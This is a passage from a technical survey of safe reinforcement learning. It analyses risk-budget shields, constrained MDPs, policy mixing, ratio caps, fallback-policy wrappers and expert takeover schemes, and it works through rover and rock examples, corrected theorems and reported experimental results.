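One way to cap the total risk is to fix a failure probability ε for the whole run in advance and divide it among the steps. Step t gets a threshold ε_t, and the thresholds add up to at most ε. Goodall and Belardinelli state a theorem based on this approach for their RECREG method. It assumes that the backup policy, if used from the start, would fail with probability below ε. At step t, the shield allows an action only if taking it and then following the backup policy has a failure probability below ε_t. By the theorem, the whole run then fails with probability at most ε, whatever the learned policy proposes.

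The proof splits the risk at the last step t at which the learned policy acted. The backup policy is in control from then on, and the check at step t limits the remaining risk to ε_t. A union bound limits the probability of a failure before step t to ε_0 + … + ε_{t−1}, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The two parts add up to at most ε. If the learned policy never acts, the only risk is the backup policy's own.

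The argument leaves out a stretch of the run. The backup policy may act for some time before the shield approves anything, and no threshold covers the risk of those steps. A rover that starts at "far" gives a counterexample. Let the total be 0.03, with a threshold of 0.0001 at step 0, 0.0299 at step 1 and zero afterwards. The backup policy's own risk is 0.0298, so the assumptions hold. At step 0 the shield blocks exploring, and the backup policy drives to "near", crashing with probability 0.02. At step 1 the shield allows the rover to explore, since 0.0298 is below 0.0299, and after that the backup policy takes it home. The failure probability is

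0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0298 = 0.0492,

which is well above 0.03.

The theorem is easy to repair. Divide the run into stretches, each beginning with an approved action and ending just before the next one. After its first action, a stretch contains only backup actions, so the chance of failing during it is at most the threshold that its first action passed. Before the first approved action the backup policy acts alone, and the chance of failing there is at most u(s₀), its failure probability from the start. The union bound then gives

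P(failure) ≤ u(s₀) + ε_0 + ε_1 + ε_2 + …

The designer should therefore subtract u(s₀) from the risk budget first and divide only the remainder. In the counterexample, the corrected bound is 0.0298 + 0.03 = 0.0598, and the true failure probability of 0.0492 is below it.

How the designer divides the budget affects when the rover can explore. With a total of 0.10 and a run of 100 steps, equal shares are at most 0.001 each, so the rover can never explore. Goodall and Belardinelli call equal shares overly conservative. For runs without a time limit, they suggest shares inversely proportional to the square of the step number. The first share would then be about 0.06 and the second about 0.015, so the rover could explore only at the first step.

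The shield wastes less of the risk budget if it counts only the actions it approves. It subtracts the full risk of each approved action from the budget and blocks any action whose risk exceeds what remains. The same proof works because the amounts subtracted on any path never exceed the starting budget. For a rover that starts at "near" with a total allowed risk of 0.10, the shield reserves 0.01 for the backup policy, which leaves a budget of 0.09. Three trips use 0.0894, and a fourth would exceed the budget.

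### Counting only the added risk

Deducting 0.0298 from the risk budget for each trip is still too much. That figure includes 0.01 for the final drive from "near" to the dock, which the rover makes only once however many trips it takes. The shield has already set aside that 0.01, so it can deduct just 0.0198 per trip.

To see why this is valid, let u(s) again be the backup policy's failure probability from state s, and let q(s, a) be the same probability if the system takes action a first. The added risk is

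d(s, a) = q(s, a) − u(s).

Since q(s, a) is the average of u over the possible next states, each step changes the expected value of u by exactly d(s, a). These changes add up along the run:

E[u(s_T)] = u(s₀) + E[d(s₀, a₀) + d(s₁, a₁) + … + d(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})].

If the backup policy takes over permanently at step T, the left-hand side is the failure probability of the whole run. If it doesn't, the left-hand side is at least the probability of having failed by step T, because u is 1 in a failure state and never negative elsewhere. This equation is a form of the performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Heck and colleagues use the same kind of sum to show that the optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

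When the backup policy acts, the added risk is zero on average, so interventions use none of the risk budget. A shield can therefore count only the added risk of each action it approves. The probability of failure stays within the budget as long as u(s₀) plus the sum of these added risks stays within it on every path. Wagener and colleagues use added risk to decide when to intervene. The table compares the two ways of counting risk with the true failure probability, assuming that the rover docks after its last trip.

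| Trips | Full risk: 0.01 + 0.0298 per trip | Added risk: 0.01 + 0.0198 per trip | True failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.099 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 0.129 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0.159 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| 35 | above 1 | 0.703 | 0.512 |

With a total of 0.10, counting added risk allows four trips instead of three. Four is also the true maximum for a fixed number of trips, since a fifth would raise the failure probability to 0.105. A small gap remains because the account counts every trip in full, even though a rover that has crashed makes no later trips.

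The coin example shows that it isn't safe to close this gap by multiplying each charge by the probability that the run gets that far, as the optimistic shield does. A shield that uses full charges deducts 1 for the harmful action on either side of the coin toss, which is more than the 0.5 available, so it blocks the action on both. This keeps the bound but rules out policies that would have met it.

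### Carrying the budget in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recover these lost policies by letting the learned policy decide where to spend its budget. They add the remaining budget b to the state. At each step the learned policy chooses an action, possibly at random, together with a budget for every state that might come next. Its choice must meet two conditions:

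- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, is at most b.
- Each next budget is at least the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from that state. A failure state therefore needs a budget of 1.

The bound follows from the test for upper bounds that Chatterjee and colleagues use. Here, the guess for the failure probability of each state-and-budget pair is its budget b. The first condition ensures that averaging over the next states never raises the guess, so the true failure probability is at most b. A run that starts with the total budget therefore fails with at most that probability.

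If the rover explores at "near" with a budget of 0.10, it still has the whole 0.10 when it reaches "far". On the drive back, the possible crash uses 0.02 × 1 of the budget, which leaves 0.08 for the 98% of cases in which the rover survives. It therefore returns to "near" with 0.08 / 0.98, or about 0.082. After the second, third and fourth trips it has 0.063, 0.044 and 0.024. A fifth trip needs 0.0298, which is more than the rover has left, but it can still explore with probability 0.72 and dock otherwise, because 0.72 × 0.0298 + 0.28 × 0.01 is about 0.024. The failure probability of the whole run is then exactly 0.10.

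In the coin example, the learned policy has to divide its budget of 0.5 before the toss. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, the reverse, or 0.5 to each side, where it may then take the harmful action half the time. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which applies to shields that use only the path so far and the current choice, because here the policy also sets a limit for the other side in advance.

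Goodall and Belardinelli describe a simpler update, which subtracts only the immediate risk of failure at each step and adjusts the remainder to account for the system having survived. This gives the same sequence of budgets for the rover, but in general the total risk can exceed the budget if every surviving state receives the same amount. Suppose the budget is 0.10, and an action is equally likely to lead to a state where the backup policy fails with probability 0.2 or to one where it never fails. The average risk is 0.10, so the action passes. If the learned policy then takes a further 0.10 risk in the safer state, the total is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. Under the conditions of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the riskier state needs the whole budget and the safer one gets none.

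If their method uses the exact lowest failure probabilities, the best policy it allows also earns as much reward as any policy that meets the limit, even one that uses the whole history of the run. Because they discount rewards but not failures, the best safe policy may have to remember its past, and the budget stores the information it needs. If the lowest failure probabilities are approximate, the achievable reward approaches the best possible as they become more accurate, provided that some policy fails with a probability strictly below the limit.

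The guarantee holds throughout training, but it requires knowing the transition probabilities of every part of the system that affects safety, though not the rewards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and a later method, ProSh, replaces this knowledge with a learned estimate of the risk. The guarantee also requires the computed minimum failure probabilities to be upper bounds on the true ones. The usual iteration from zero gives lower bounds if it stops early, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which approaches the true values from above and below.

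They tested the method on six tasks, using the standard learning algorithm PPO to train the policy:

| Task | States | Steps per run | Failure limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.001 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 250 | 0.05 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 600 | 0.01 |
| Pac-Man | over 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

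In the streaming task, the agent had to keep a data buffer from running empty, and a run failed if the agent used the fast setting in more than half the steps. In the colour bomb and bridge tasks, the agent moved on a grid with bombs or lava and sometimes slipped in a random direction. For Pac-Man, the safety model left out the coins because they don't affect whether the ghost catches the player.

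The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every task, and in the four grid tasks its return reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1. It learned more slowly than unshielded PPO, especially in the bridge tasks, where the direct route runs too close to the lava and the agent had to find a longer one. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two common methods that limit expected cost, seemed to learn the constraint, but neither achieved a good return on every task. With the limit relaxed to 0.5, CPO succeeded at streaming and the smaller colour bomb task, though more slowly, and PPO-Lagrangian still failed to converge on either.

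Dividing the budget this precisely makes learning harder, because the policy must choose a number for every possible next state as well as an action. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the method with their own on four tasks, giving both exact knowledge of the dynamics. Their method got higher returns on all four, including 26.3 versus 19.0 on the larger colour bomb task and 1.00 versus 0.93 on the bridge.

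Each method also fell slightly short of the required safety once. The simpler update measured 0.951 on the streaming task, which required 0.96, and state augmentation measured 0.985 on colour bomb, which required 0.99. Neither shortfall is larger than the reported margin of error. State augmentation's shortfall is probably due to chance, given the proof, but the simpler update has no such proof.

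### Limits on expected cost

Most safe reinforcement learning methods do not track a risk budget during the run. They treat the task as a constrained Markov decision process and look for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost is below a limit. Goodall and Belardinelli object that this enforces safety only in expectation. Their objection matters when the cost measures something like time spent in a danger zone, because an average of five dangerous steps per run could mean five in every run, or 500 in one run out of a hundred and none in the others. It matters little when the only cost is 1 for failure, because the limit then applies to the failure probability.

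For a one-off failure, the point at which the limit begins to hold matters more. The usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts the size of the penalty until the policy meets the limit. Chow and colleagues point out that the resulting policy is safe only asymptotically, with little assurance about the policies used during training. Adjusting the penalty and the policy together can also be numerically unstable.

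An expected-cost limit also allows policies whose remaining risk stays constant during a run, whereas under a risk budget the remaining risk falls after every trip. Suppose the rover has no memory and, whenever it is at "near", explores with probability 5/6 and docks otherwise. Its failure probability is exactly 0.10. It makes about 4.5 trips on average, the same as the rover that spends its whole budget, because the added-risk equation fixes the average at (0.10 − 0.01) / 0.0198 for any such policy with a failure probability of 0.10. After surviving twenty trips, the memoryless rover is as likely as ever to set out again, and its failure probability from that point is still 0.10.

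Chow and colleagues turn the limit on the whole run into a condition that a learner can check in each state. They start from a baseline policy that already meets the limit, such as the backup policy. They give each state s a number L(s), which is the baseline's expected cost from s plus some slack for each expected remaining step. They choose the slack so that L at the start is no more than the limit. A new policy is acceptable if, in every state s, its immediate cost plus the average of L over the next states is at most L(s). Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that the new policy's expected total cost from the start is at most L there, so it also meets the limit. Control engineers call L a Lyapunov function.

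For a rover that starts at "near" with a limit of 0.10, the backup policy has a risk of 0.01 and takes one step, so the slack is 0.09 per step. From "far" it takes 1.98 steps on average, which gives

L(far) = 0.0298 + 1.98 × 0.09 ≈ 0.208.

Always exploring at "near" violates the condition because 0.208 is more than 0.10. Exploring with probability 0.45 and docking otherwise satisfies it, with a true failure probability of only 0.026. The learner can then use this policy as the new baseline and repeat the calculation, which raises the probability of exploring to 0.66. Further rounds bring it closer to 5/6, where the policy's failure probability reaches the limit. Every policy along the way is safe, unlike those a Lagrangian method tries.

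Chow and colleagues prove that a single round can include the best possible policy, but only if the baseline is already close enough to it, which is hard to check. Huh and Yang apply the condition directly to the failure probability and use it to find the safest policy instead of the most rewarding one. Each new policy's safe set contains the previous policy's. To enlarge the set faster, they explore with the riskiest policy that still satisfies the condition. Otherwise, a learner that assumes unvisited states are dangerous would avoid them and never find out that some are safe.

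These guarantees assume that the learner knows the costs exactly. If it estimates them from sampled runs, an error in L can let an unsafe policy pass. For large problems, Huh and Yang train neural networks and replace the condition with a penalty, which discourages violations but no longer guarantees that every update satisfies the condition.

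## What a random or switched mixture of two policies preserves

A risk budget works only if the shield can estimate the risk of each proposed action. Without such estimates, a designer can still limit the learned policy's influence by mixing it with the backup policy. There are four common ways to do this:

- choose one policy at random at the start of a run and follow it to the end;
- choose between the two at random again at every step;
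- compute both policies' actions and execute a weighted average;
- switch between the policies by a rule, such as a threshold on an estimate of future reward.

Different ways of mixing two policies can have very different effects on safety. Suppose a robot is driving straight at the middle of a rock that is three lanes wide and two steps away. One policy moves one lane left at each step, and the other moves one lane right. Each policy always clears the rock, so a robot that picks one for the whole run is safe. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin at every step, in half of all runs it moves once left and once right, and hits the rock. If it averages the two actions, it drives straight ahead and hits the rock every time.

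### Choosing one policy for the whole run

If the learned policy controls a whole run with probability w and the backup policy controls it otherwise, the failure probability is exactly

P(failure) = (1 − w) · u_backup + w · u_learned,

where u_backup and u_learned are the two policies' own failure probabilities from the start. A rover that explores forever is certain to crash, so with w = 0.1 and a start at "near" the result is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109.

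To meet a limit ε, the designer can use the learned policy in at most a fraction (ε − u_backup) / (u_learned − u_backup) of the runs. With a limit of 0.10, the rover can use its learned policy in 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9%, of runs. This fraction doesn't depend on the length of a run. The designer doesn't need to know anything about the learned policy, because assuming that it always fails, by setting u_learned to 1, gives a valid fraction.

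Expected costs and rewards average in the same way, so this kind of mixing is useful in constrained Markov decision processes. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that randomly picks either a known safe policy or a newly computed one at the start of each episode, with probabilities set so that the mixture stays within every cost limit. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) raises the new policy's weight in stages and proves by induction that every resulting mixture satisfies the constraint with high probability.

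*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture only in its proof. The algorithm looks for a policy that meets a cautious version of the constraint, with a margin for uncertainty about the environment. Early in training there may be no such policy, so the algorithm runs a known safe policy until it has enough data. The proof mixes that safe policy with the best policy to show that the cautious constraint can be met once there is enough data. The number of episodes that use the safe policy grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

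The mixture in that proof has a precise definition. For each step, state and action, take the probability that a run under the safe policy is in that state and takes that action, and average it with the same probability for the best policy. Some single policy always produces these averaged probabilities. It chooses at random at every step, but its weights depend on the state and the time: the weight on the learned policy is

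w · p_learned(s, t) / (w · p_learned(s, t) + (1 − w) · p_backup(s, t)),

where p_learned(s, t) is the probability that the learned policy, acting alone, is in state s at step t, and p_backup(s, t) is the same for the backup policy. By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that someone who saw only the current state would give to the learned policy being in charge. In the rock example, the weights are equal at the start. After one step to the left, all the weight is on the policy that moves left, and the robot clears the rock. For the rover, the backup policy never drives from "near" to "far". A rover that reaches "far" therefore gives all the weight to the learned policy and explores until it crashes, which again produces a failure probability of 0.109.

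The limit holds only on average over the initial draw. If the draw picks the learned policy, the run fails with probability u_learned, which is 1 for the exploring rover.

### Choosing again at every step

Now let the rover choose at every step, exploring with probability 0.1 and following the backup policy with probability 0.9. Its failure probabilities satisfy

u(near) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × u(far)

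u(far) = 0.9 × (0.02 + 0.98 × u(near)) + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × u(far)),

and the solution is u(near) = 0.0134 and u(far) = 0.0437. So with the same 10% weight on the learned policy, the rover crashes in 1.3% of runs instead of 10.9%.

Exploring is dangerous for the rover mainly when it goes on for many steps, and here the backup policy usually interrupts it after one. In the rock example, the interruption is dangerous because each policy relies on finishing what it started. The rover's advantage comes partly from exploring less, with an average of about 0.12 exploring steps per run, compared with 1.1 when it chooses once per run. Each exploring step is also safer, adding about 0.027 to the failure probability, compared with 0.09.

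Since per-step mixing can be either better or worse than per-run mixing, a guarantee needs a bound that covers the worst case. One such bound assumes nothing about the learned policy. Over T steps, the learned policy never acts with probability (1 − w)^T, and in that case the run is an ordinary run of the backup policy. In the worst case, every run in which the learned policy does act ends in failure. Therefore

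P(failure within T steps) ≤ u_backup + 1 − (1 − w)^T.

A tighter bound is available if each learned action adds at most d to the failure probability. The added risk of a randomly chosen action is then at most w · d on average, because backup actions add nothing. Summing over the run, as in the previous section, gives

P(failure within T steps) ≤ u_backup + w · T · d.

For the rover, exploring adds the most risk at "far", where d = 0.1268 − 0.0298 = 0.097. The table compares the two bounds over ten steps with the true probability of ever crashing when the rover starts at "near".

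| Weight w on the learned policy | Ever crashes, one choice per run | Ever crashes, choice at every step | Bound with no assumption, 10 steps | Bound from added risk, 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.106 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.013 | 0.661 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.107 | above 1 | 0.495 |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 0.815 | above 1 | 0.883 |

Both bounds get worse as the horizon grows. With a limit of 0.10 over 100 steps, the assumption-free bound allows a weight of 0.0009 and the added-risk bound allows 0.009, but the rover could use about 0.49. Much of the gap comes from counting all T steps when most runs end sooner. With w = 0.1, a run lasts 1.23 steps on average, and replacing T with that figure reduces the added-risk bound to 0.022. However, the designer then needs to know the average run length under the mixed policy.

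In the rock example, if the backup policy moves left and the learned policy moves right, a single learned action can turn certain success into certain failure, so d = 1 and the added-risk bound is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. The assumption-free bound is 0.75, and the true failure probability is 0.5.

### Capping how far the new policy departs from a safe one

These bounds allow for a learned policy that does things the backup policy would never do. A much smaller bound is possible if the new policy may only shift the odds among actions that a safe policy already takes. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, prove a bound of this type. They start from a "base" policy that chooses its actions at random and has a known limit on its failure probability. If the new policy never gives any action more than α times its probability under the base policy, then over T steps

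P(failure, new policy) ≤ α^T × P(failure, base policy).

The probability of a path is the product of the starting state's probability and, for each step, the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Changing the policy affects only the action probabilities, and each of these grows by a factor of at most α, so a path of T steps becomes at most α^T times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure gives the bound. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or even what causes failures, as long as the environment stays the same.

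Suppose the base policy fails with probability 0.001 and runs last 100 steps. With α = 1.01, the factor is 1.01^100 ≈ 2.7, so the bound is 0.0027. With α = 1.1, the factor is nearly 13,800 and the bound is about 13.8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the bound below 0.01, α can be at most about 1.023.

A policy that respects the ratio cap α = 1.01 differs from the base policy in at most about 1% of its choices. Per-step mixing with w = 0.01 changes about as much, but its assumption-free bound on the probability of failure is 0.635 instead of 0.0027. Mixing guarantees only that each safe action keeps at least 1 − w times its old probability, which gives a lower bound on the probability of success. The ratio cap bounds the probability of failure directly, by a multiple of the base policy's failure probability, which was already small.

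However, the base policy has to be random. The rover's backup policy always heads for the dock, so its probability of exploring is zero, and no value of α allows a new policy to explore. If the backup policy already explored 10% of the time at "near", a policy with α = 1.01 could explore 10.1% of the time there.

To enforce the cap, Cloete and colleagues replace the task policy's action distribution at each step with the closest one, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that respects α. They assume that both policies draw each component of an action independently from a normal distribution, which makes the search a convex optimisation problem that takes milliseconds to solve. The resulting distribution must be narrower than the base policy's, since a wider one would have an unbounded density ratio to the base policy in its tails. Its mean must also stay close to the base policy's. For a one-dimensional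 action and α = 1.01, it can shift by at most about 1% of the base policy's standard deviation.

This projection can make an existing task policy safe to deploy, and it can also be used during training. In Projected PPO, a variant of the standard PPO algorithm, only the projected policy acts in the environment. The updates also keep the task policy close to its projection, so that it learns to do well under the cap.

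Cloete and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an upper bound of 0.009 on its failure probability. They reduced the control frequency tenfold and limited runs to 21 steps to keep T small. To make the robot faster, they then either projected a task policy trained without regard for the hazard or trained one with Projected PPO. They ran 1,000 test episodes at each α.

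| α | Guaranteed bound | Bound from observed violations, Projected PPO | Average steps to the goal, Projected PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.009 | about 0.025 | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 0.1 | about 0.025 | 13.7 |
| 1.25 | 1 | about 0.025 | not stated |
| 100 | none | about 0.025 | 12.0 |

The bound from observed violations is higher than 0.009 even at α = 1, where the robot follows the base policy, because the two figures come from different numbers of runs and fewer runs give a looser bound. As α increased, the bound from observed violations stayed flat while the guaranteed bound rose to 1. The theorem assumes that every step of every failing path becomes more likely by the full factor α, whereas the trained policy used its freedom to cut the corner around the hazard more precisely. Accepting a guaranteed failure probability of 0.1 made the robot only about 2% faster, and the larger gains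 were all beyond the range of the guarantee. The policy trained without regard for the hazard got down to 11.3 steps at α = 100, but with many more violations.

In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues choose the cap from data instead of from a worst-case formula. To estimate the risk at each possible cap, they reweight the safe policy's recorded actions by the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the safe policy's. Because picking the loosest cap that looks safe would favour estimates that are too low by luck, they add a conservative correction and accept a cap only if every stricter one also passes. At run time, their procedure draws actions and randomly rejects some, so that the rest follow the capped policy.

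The guarantee covers the expected loss from finite data and needs no model of the environment. Its basic setting is a single decision, such as answering a medical question or proposing a protein sequence, so it has no factor that grows with the length of a run. In the sequence-design experiments, moderate caps even improved the results, because the program used fewer evaluations on infeasible proposals.

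### Averaging the actions

Many controllers output numbers, such as a steering angle or an insulin dose, which are easy to average. But the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. For example, steering left and steering right may both avoid a rock, while their average hits it. The average is always safe if the safe actions in each state form an interval or, for actions with several components, a convex set. Insulin doses usually meet this condition. If two and four units are both safe for a patient, three units usually are too.

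Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, use the average

action = β(s) · safe action + (1 − β(s)) · learned action.

The safe action comes from a controller that plans several steps ahead with an estimated model and rules out any plan that crosses a safety limit. The learned action comes from SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A neural network outputs the weight β(s), which starts close to 1 in every state. Training then adjusts it to maximise the expected reward. Rarely visited states contribute little to this training, so the safe controller stays dominant there.

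Their theorem bounds the difference in expected reward between the combined policy and the safe controller. The bound is proportional to 1 − β(s) and to the distance between the two actions. As stated, it uses only the weight in the starting state, but the weight can change during a run, so the inequality needs the largest value of 1 − β(s) over all the states the run might visit. The theorem also bounds reward rather than the probability of failure. Assigning a reward of −1 to failure would turn it into a bound on discounted failure, but the constant contains the number of states and a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99.

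The evidence for safety is therefore experimental. Tian and colleagues counted failures in the first 100 training episodes on four simulated systems, averaged over five repetitions:

| Method | Blood glucose, simple model | Blood glucose, detailed model | Chemical reactor | Cart-pole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
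| Learned correction added to a planner's action | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The averaged policy's final rewards matched or exceeded SAC's and were much higher than the safe controller's. Further tests on the simple glucose model used a simulated patient whose parameters differed from the controller's estimates. Failures occurred only when two parameters were both at or below three-eighths of their estimated values, and the safe controller's wrong predictions caused every failure.

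*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes AutoSafe, a method that sets the weight according to a measured safety margin. The learned action gets most of the weight well inside the safe region, and the safe policy has full control at the boundary. In the example of the robot and the rock, the averaging would end in time if the boundary were far enough from the rock for the safe policy to steer around it. At the boundary, the method relies on the safe policy's ability to recover, as a shield does.

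### Letting the learned policy act only finitely often

Arbitrary switching between two policies can also keep a system from reaching a goal that each policy would reach alone, as Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) point out in *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*. Suppose, for example, that one policy drives a rover clockwise around a circular track to its dock, and the other drives it anticlockwise. If a rule alternates between them at every step, the rover moves back and forth forever.

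Their solution keeps the guarantee of a "fallback policy", a simple controller that reaches the task's goal but does so inefficiently. It relies on the critic, the part of a learning agent that estimates future reward. The agent stores the critic's value from the last time it made progress, and at each step:

1. The agent tries to update the critic so that the value of the current state exceeds the stored value by at least a fixed amount ν.
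2. If it succeeds, it stores the new value and the learned policy acts.
3. If not, the fallback policy acts. With a probability that shrinks geometrically over time, however, the learned policy acts anyway.

The method is called "critic as a Lyapunov function" (CALF) because the stored value must move steadily in one direction, like the Lyapunov function control engineers use to prove stability.

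By the theorem, if the fallback policy reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − η from every state, the combined agent does too. This holds during training, however bad the learned policy is, because the learned policy acts only finitely often. The critic's values are bounded above, and each success raises the stored value by at least ν, so there can be only finitely many successes. The exceptions in the third step are also finite in number, averaging at most 1/(1 − λ) if their probability shrinks by a factor λ each time. After the learned policy's last action, the fallback policy stays in control and reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − η from whatever state the system is in.

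If the fallback policy's choices depend only on the current state, a guarantee that it succeeds with probability at least 97% from every state implies that it succeeds with probability 1. However long a run has gone on without success, the policy still has a probability of at least 1 − η of succeeding from the current state, so by Lévy's zero–one law, the probability that it never succeeds is zero. This also closes a gap in the proof, which treats the moment after the last learned action as an ordinary starting point, even though knowing that no further learned action will follow is information about the future.

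The theorem can't apply to a system with a failure state, because no policy reaches the goal from there. A learned policy that acts only finitely often can still make an irreversible mistake. If it controls the rover for just the first five steps from "near", the rover drives to "far" and explores there four times, surviving with probability 0.9^4 = 0.656. If it survives, the backup policy brings it home with probability 0.970. The failure probability is therefore about 0.36, compared with 0.01 for the backup policy alone. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) states that its version of the method neither detects nor prevents violations of safety constraints.

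In experiments on six simulated systems, Osinenko and colleagues found that their agent learned much faster than six standard algorithms and ended with rewards that were as good or better. On the inverted pendulum, it came close to the best achievable performance in well under 20,000 steps, while SAC needed about 80,000. *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target while avoiding an area that would slow it down. The robot reached the target in 100% of episodes, compared with at most 30% for PPO. The same agent without the fallback policy succeeded in about 50%, which suggests that the fallback accounts for much of the difference.

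These agents have to learn with the fallback policy built in, but *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea as a wrapper around policies that are already trained. The critic stays fixed, and the learned policy acts whenever the current state's value exceeds the best value so far by at least ν. Otherwise, the learned policy acts at step t with probability p · λ^t, where p sets the initial trust in that policy, and the fallback policy acts the rest of the time. By the same proof, the number of improvements is at most the gap between the critic's highest possible value and its value at the start, divided by ν.

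The wrapper was tested on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, with learned policies saved early, midway and late in training. With p = 0, the system reached the goal in all 30 trials of every experiment and earned more reward than the fallback policy alone. With p = 0.95, its reward was close to the learned policy's, but with early and midway policies it sometimes failed to reach the goal.

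Bolychev and colleagues attribute these misses to test episodes that were shorter than the time the theorem may require. With their settings of λ = 0.9999 and p = 0.95, the learned policy is still allowed to act with probability 0.86 after 1,000 steps, the length of a cart-pole test. On average it would get up to 9,500 such exceptions in total. The theorem is about what happens eventually, and these episodes ended when the fallback policy had barely begun to take over.

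With stronger assumptions about the fallback policy and the critic, the 2025 paper also bounds how long the system takes to settle near the goal and how far it strays on the way. The 2026 version gives a new analysis of both, with weaker assumptions about the fallback policy. In tests on four simulated systems, Malaniya and colleagues report that the wrapper could reach the goal at the highest possible observed rate while still performing the task well. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) describes a related method that also uses a critic to decide when the learned policy acts. It notes that systems often reach the goal in practice even when the theorem's conditions on the critic are not enforced, because a capable baseline policy can correct the learned policy's mistakes.

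## Handing control to an expert: bounds that depend on the expert's errors

A backup policy only has to reach safety, so engineers can often prove or simulate that it will. An expert policy must also do the task, such as driving through traffic, and there is usually no proof that it is safe while doing so. At best, the designer knows how often it makes a mistake. A human expert can also miss the moment to step in, and can't watch a learning program for millions of steps. Failure bounds for handing control to an expert therefore depend on the expert's error rates.

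### Expert Guided Policy Optimization

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, compare their method, EGPO, to a driving instructor who sits beside a student. At each step:

1. The learned policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. A switch looks up E(a|s), the probability that the expert would choose that action there.
3. If E(a|s) is at least a threshold η, the system executes the action.
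4. Otherwise the expert takes over and chooses an action from its own distribution.

The switch doesn't need a model of the environment, because it tests whether the expert might have taken the same action, not where the action leads. With η = 0 every action passes the test, and with η = 1 the expert is in control almost all the time.

The safety theorem assumes that in every state, the expert's next action leads to an unsafe state with probability at most ε. It then states that

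V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)).

- V is the expected number of unsafe steps under the mixed policy, discounted by γ. It is at least as large as the discounted failure probability, since every failed run contains at least one unsafe step.
- K is the size of the set of actions that pass the switch, in the state where this set is largest. If there is a finite list of actions, K is the number that pass. It can't exceed 1/η, because the expert's probabilities add up to 1.

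If the expert drives alone, an error rate of ε per step gives a discounted total of at most ε/(1 − γ), which is the first term. The other two terms are the added risk from letting the learned policy act, which Peng and colleagues calculate with the performance difference lemma, using the expert in place of the backup policy. The learned policy's action may be unsafe immediately. The expert assigns each permitted action a probability of at least η but assigns all unsafe actions a combined probability of at most ε, so the unsafe part of the permitted set has a size of at most ε/η. The action may also lead to a state where the expert is more likely to fail later. That later risk is at most ε/(1 − γ), and the proof counts this amount for every permitted action at every step.

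These extra terms make the bound very loose. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the bound is 0.1 for the expert alone but 0.1 × (1 + 20 + 99) = 12 for the mixed policy, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

Adding up the immediate risk at each step gives a much tighter bound. Suppose there are finitely many actions, each with a deterministic outcome. If an unsafe action passed the switch, the expert would choose it with probability at least η, so the expert's error rate would be at least η. When ε is below η, no unsafe action can pass. Only the expert's own mistakes remain, so the mixed policy has the same bound as the expert, 0.1. If outcomes are random, a permitted action can be unsafe with probability up to ε/η, or 0.02 here, and the discounted total risk is at most 2.

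Neither argument works for continuous actions such as steering angles, where E(a|s) is a probability density. Suppose a narrow band of angles leads to a crash. The expert steers into the band less often as it gets narrower, so ε can be arbitrarily small. But a learned policy can choose an angle in the band every time, and the switch allows it as long as the expert's density there is at least η. The proof fails in this case because it assumes the learned policy's density never exceeds 1. The driving experiments use continuous steering and acceleration, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

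The assumption about ε also takes the place of a shield's recoverability check. If a car is already sliding into a wall, any action the expert takes is unsafe, so ε would have to be 1. Assuming a small ε in every state therefore means assuming that the learned policy can never bring the system to a state where the expert cannot prevent failure.

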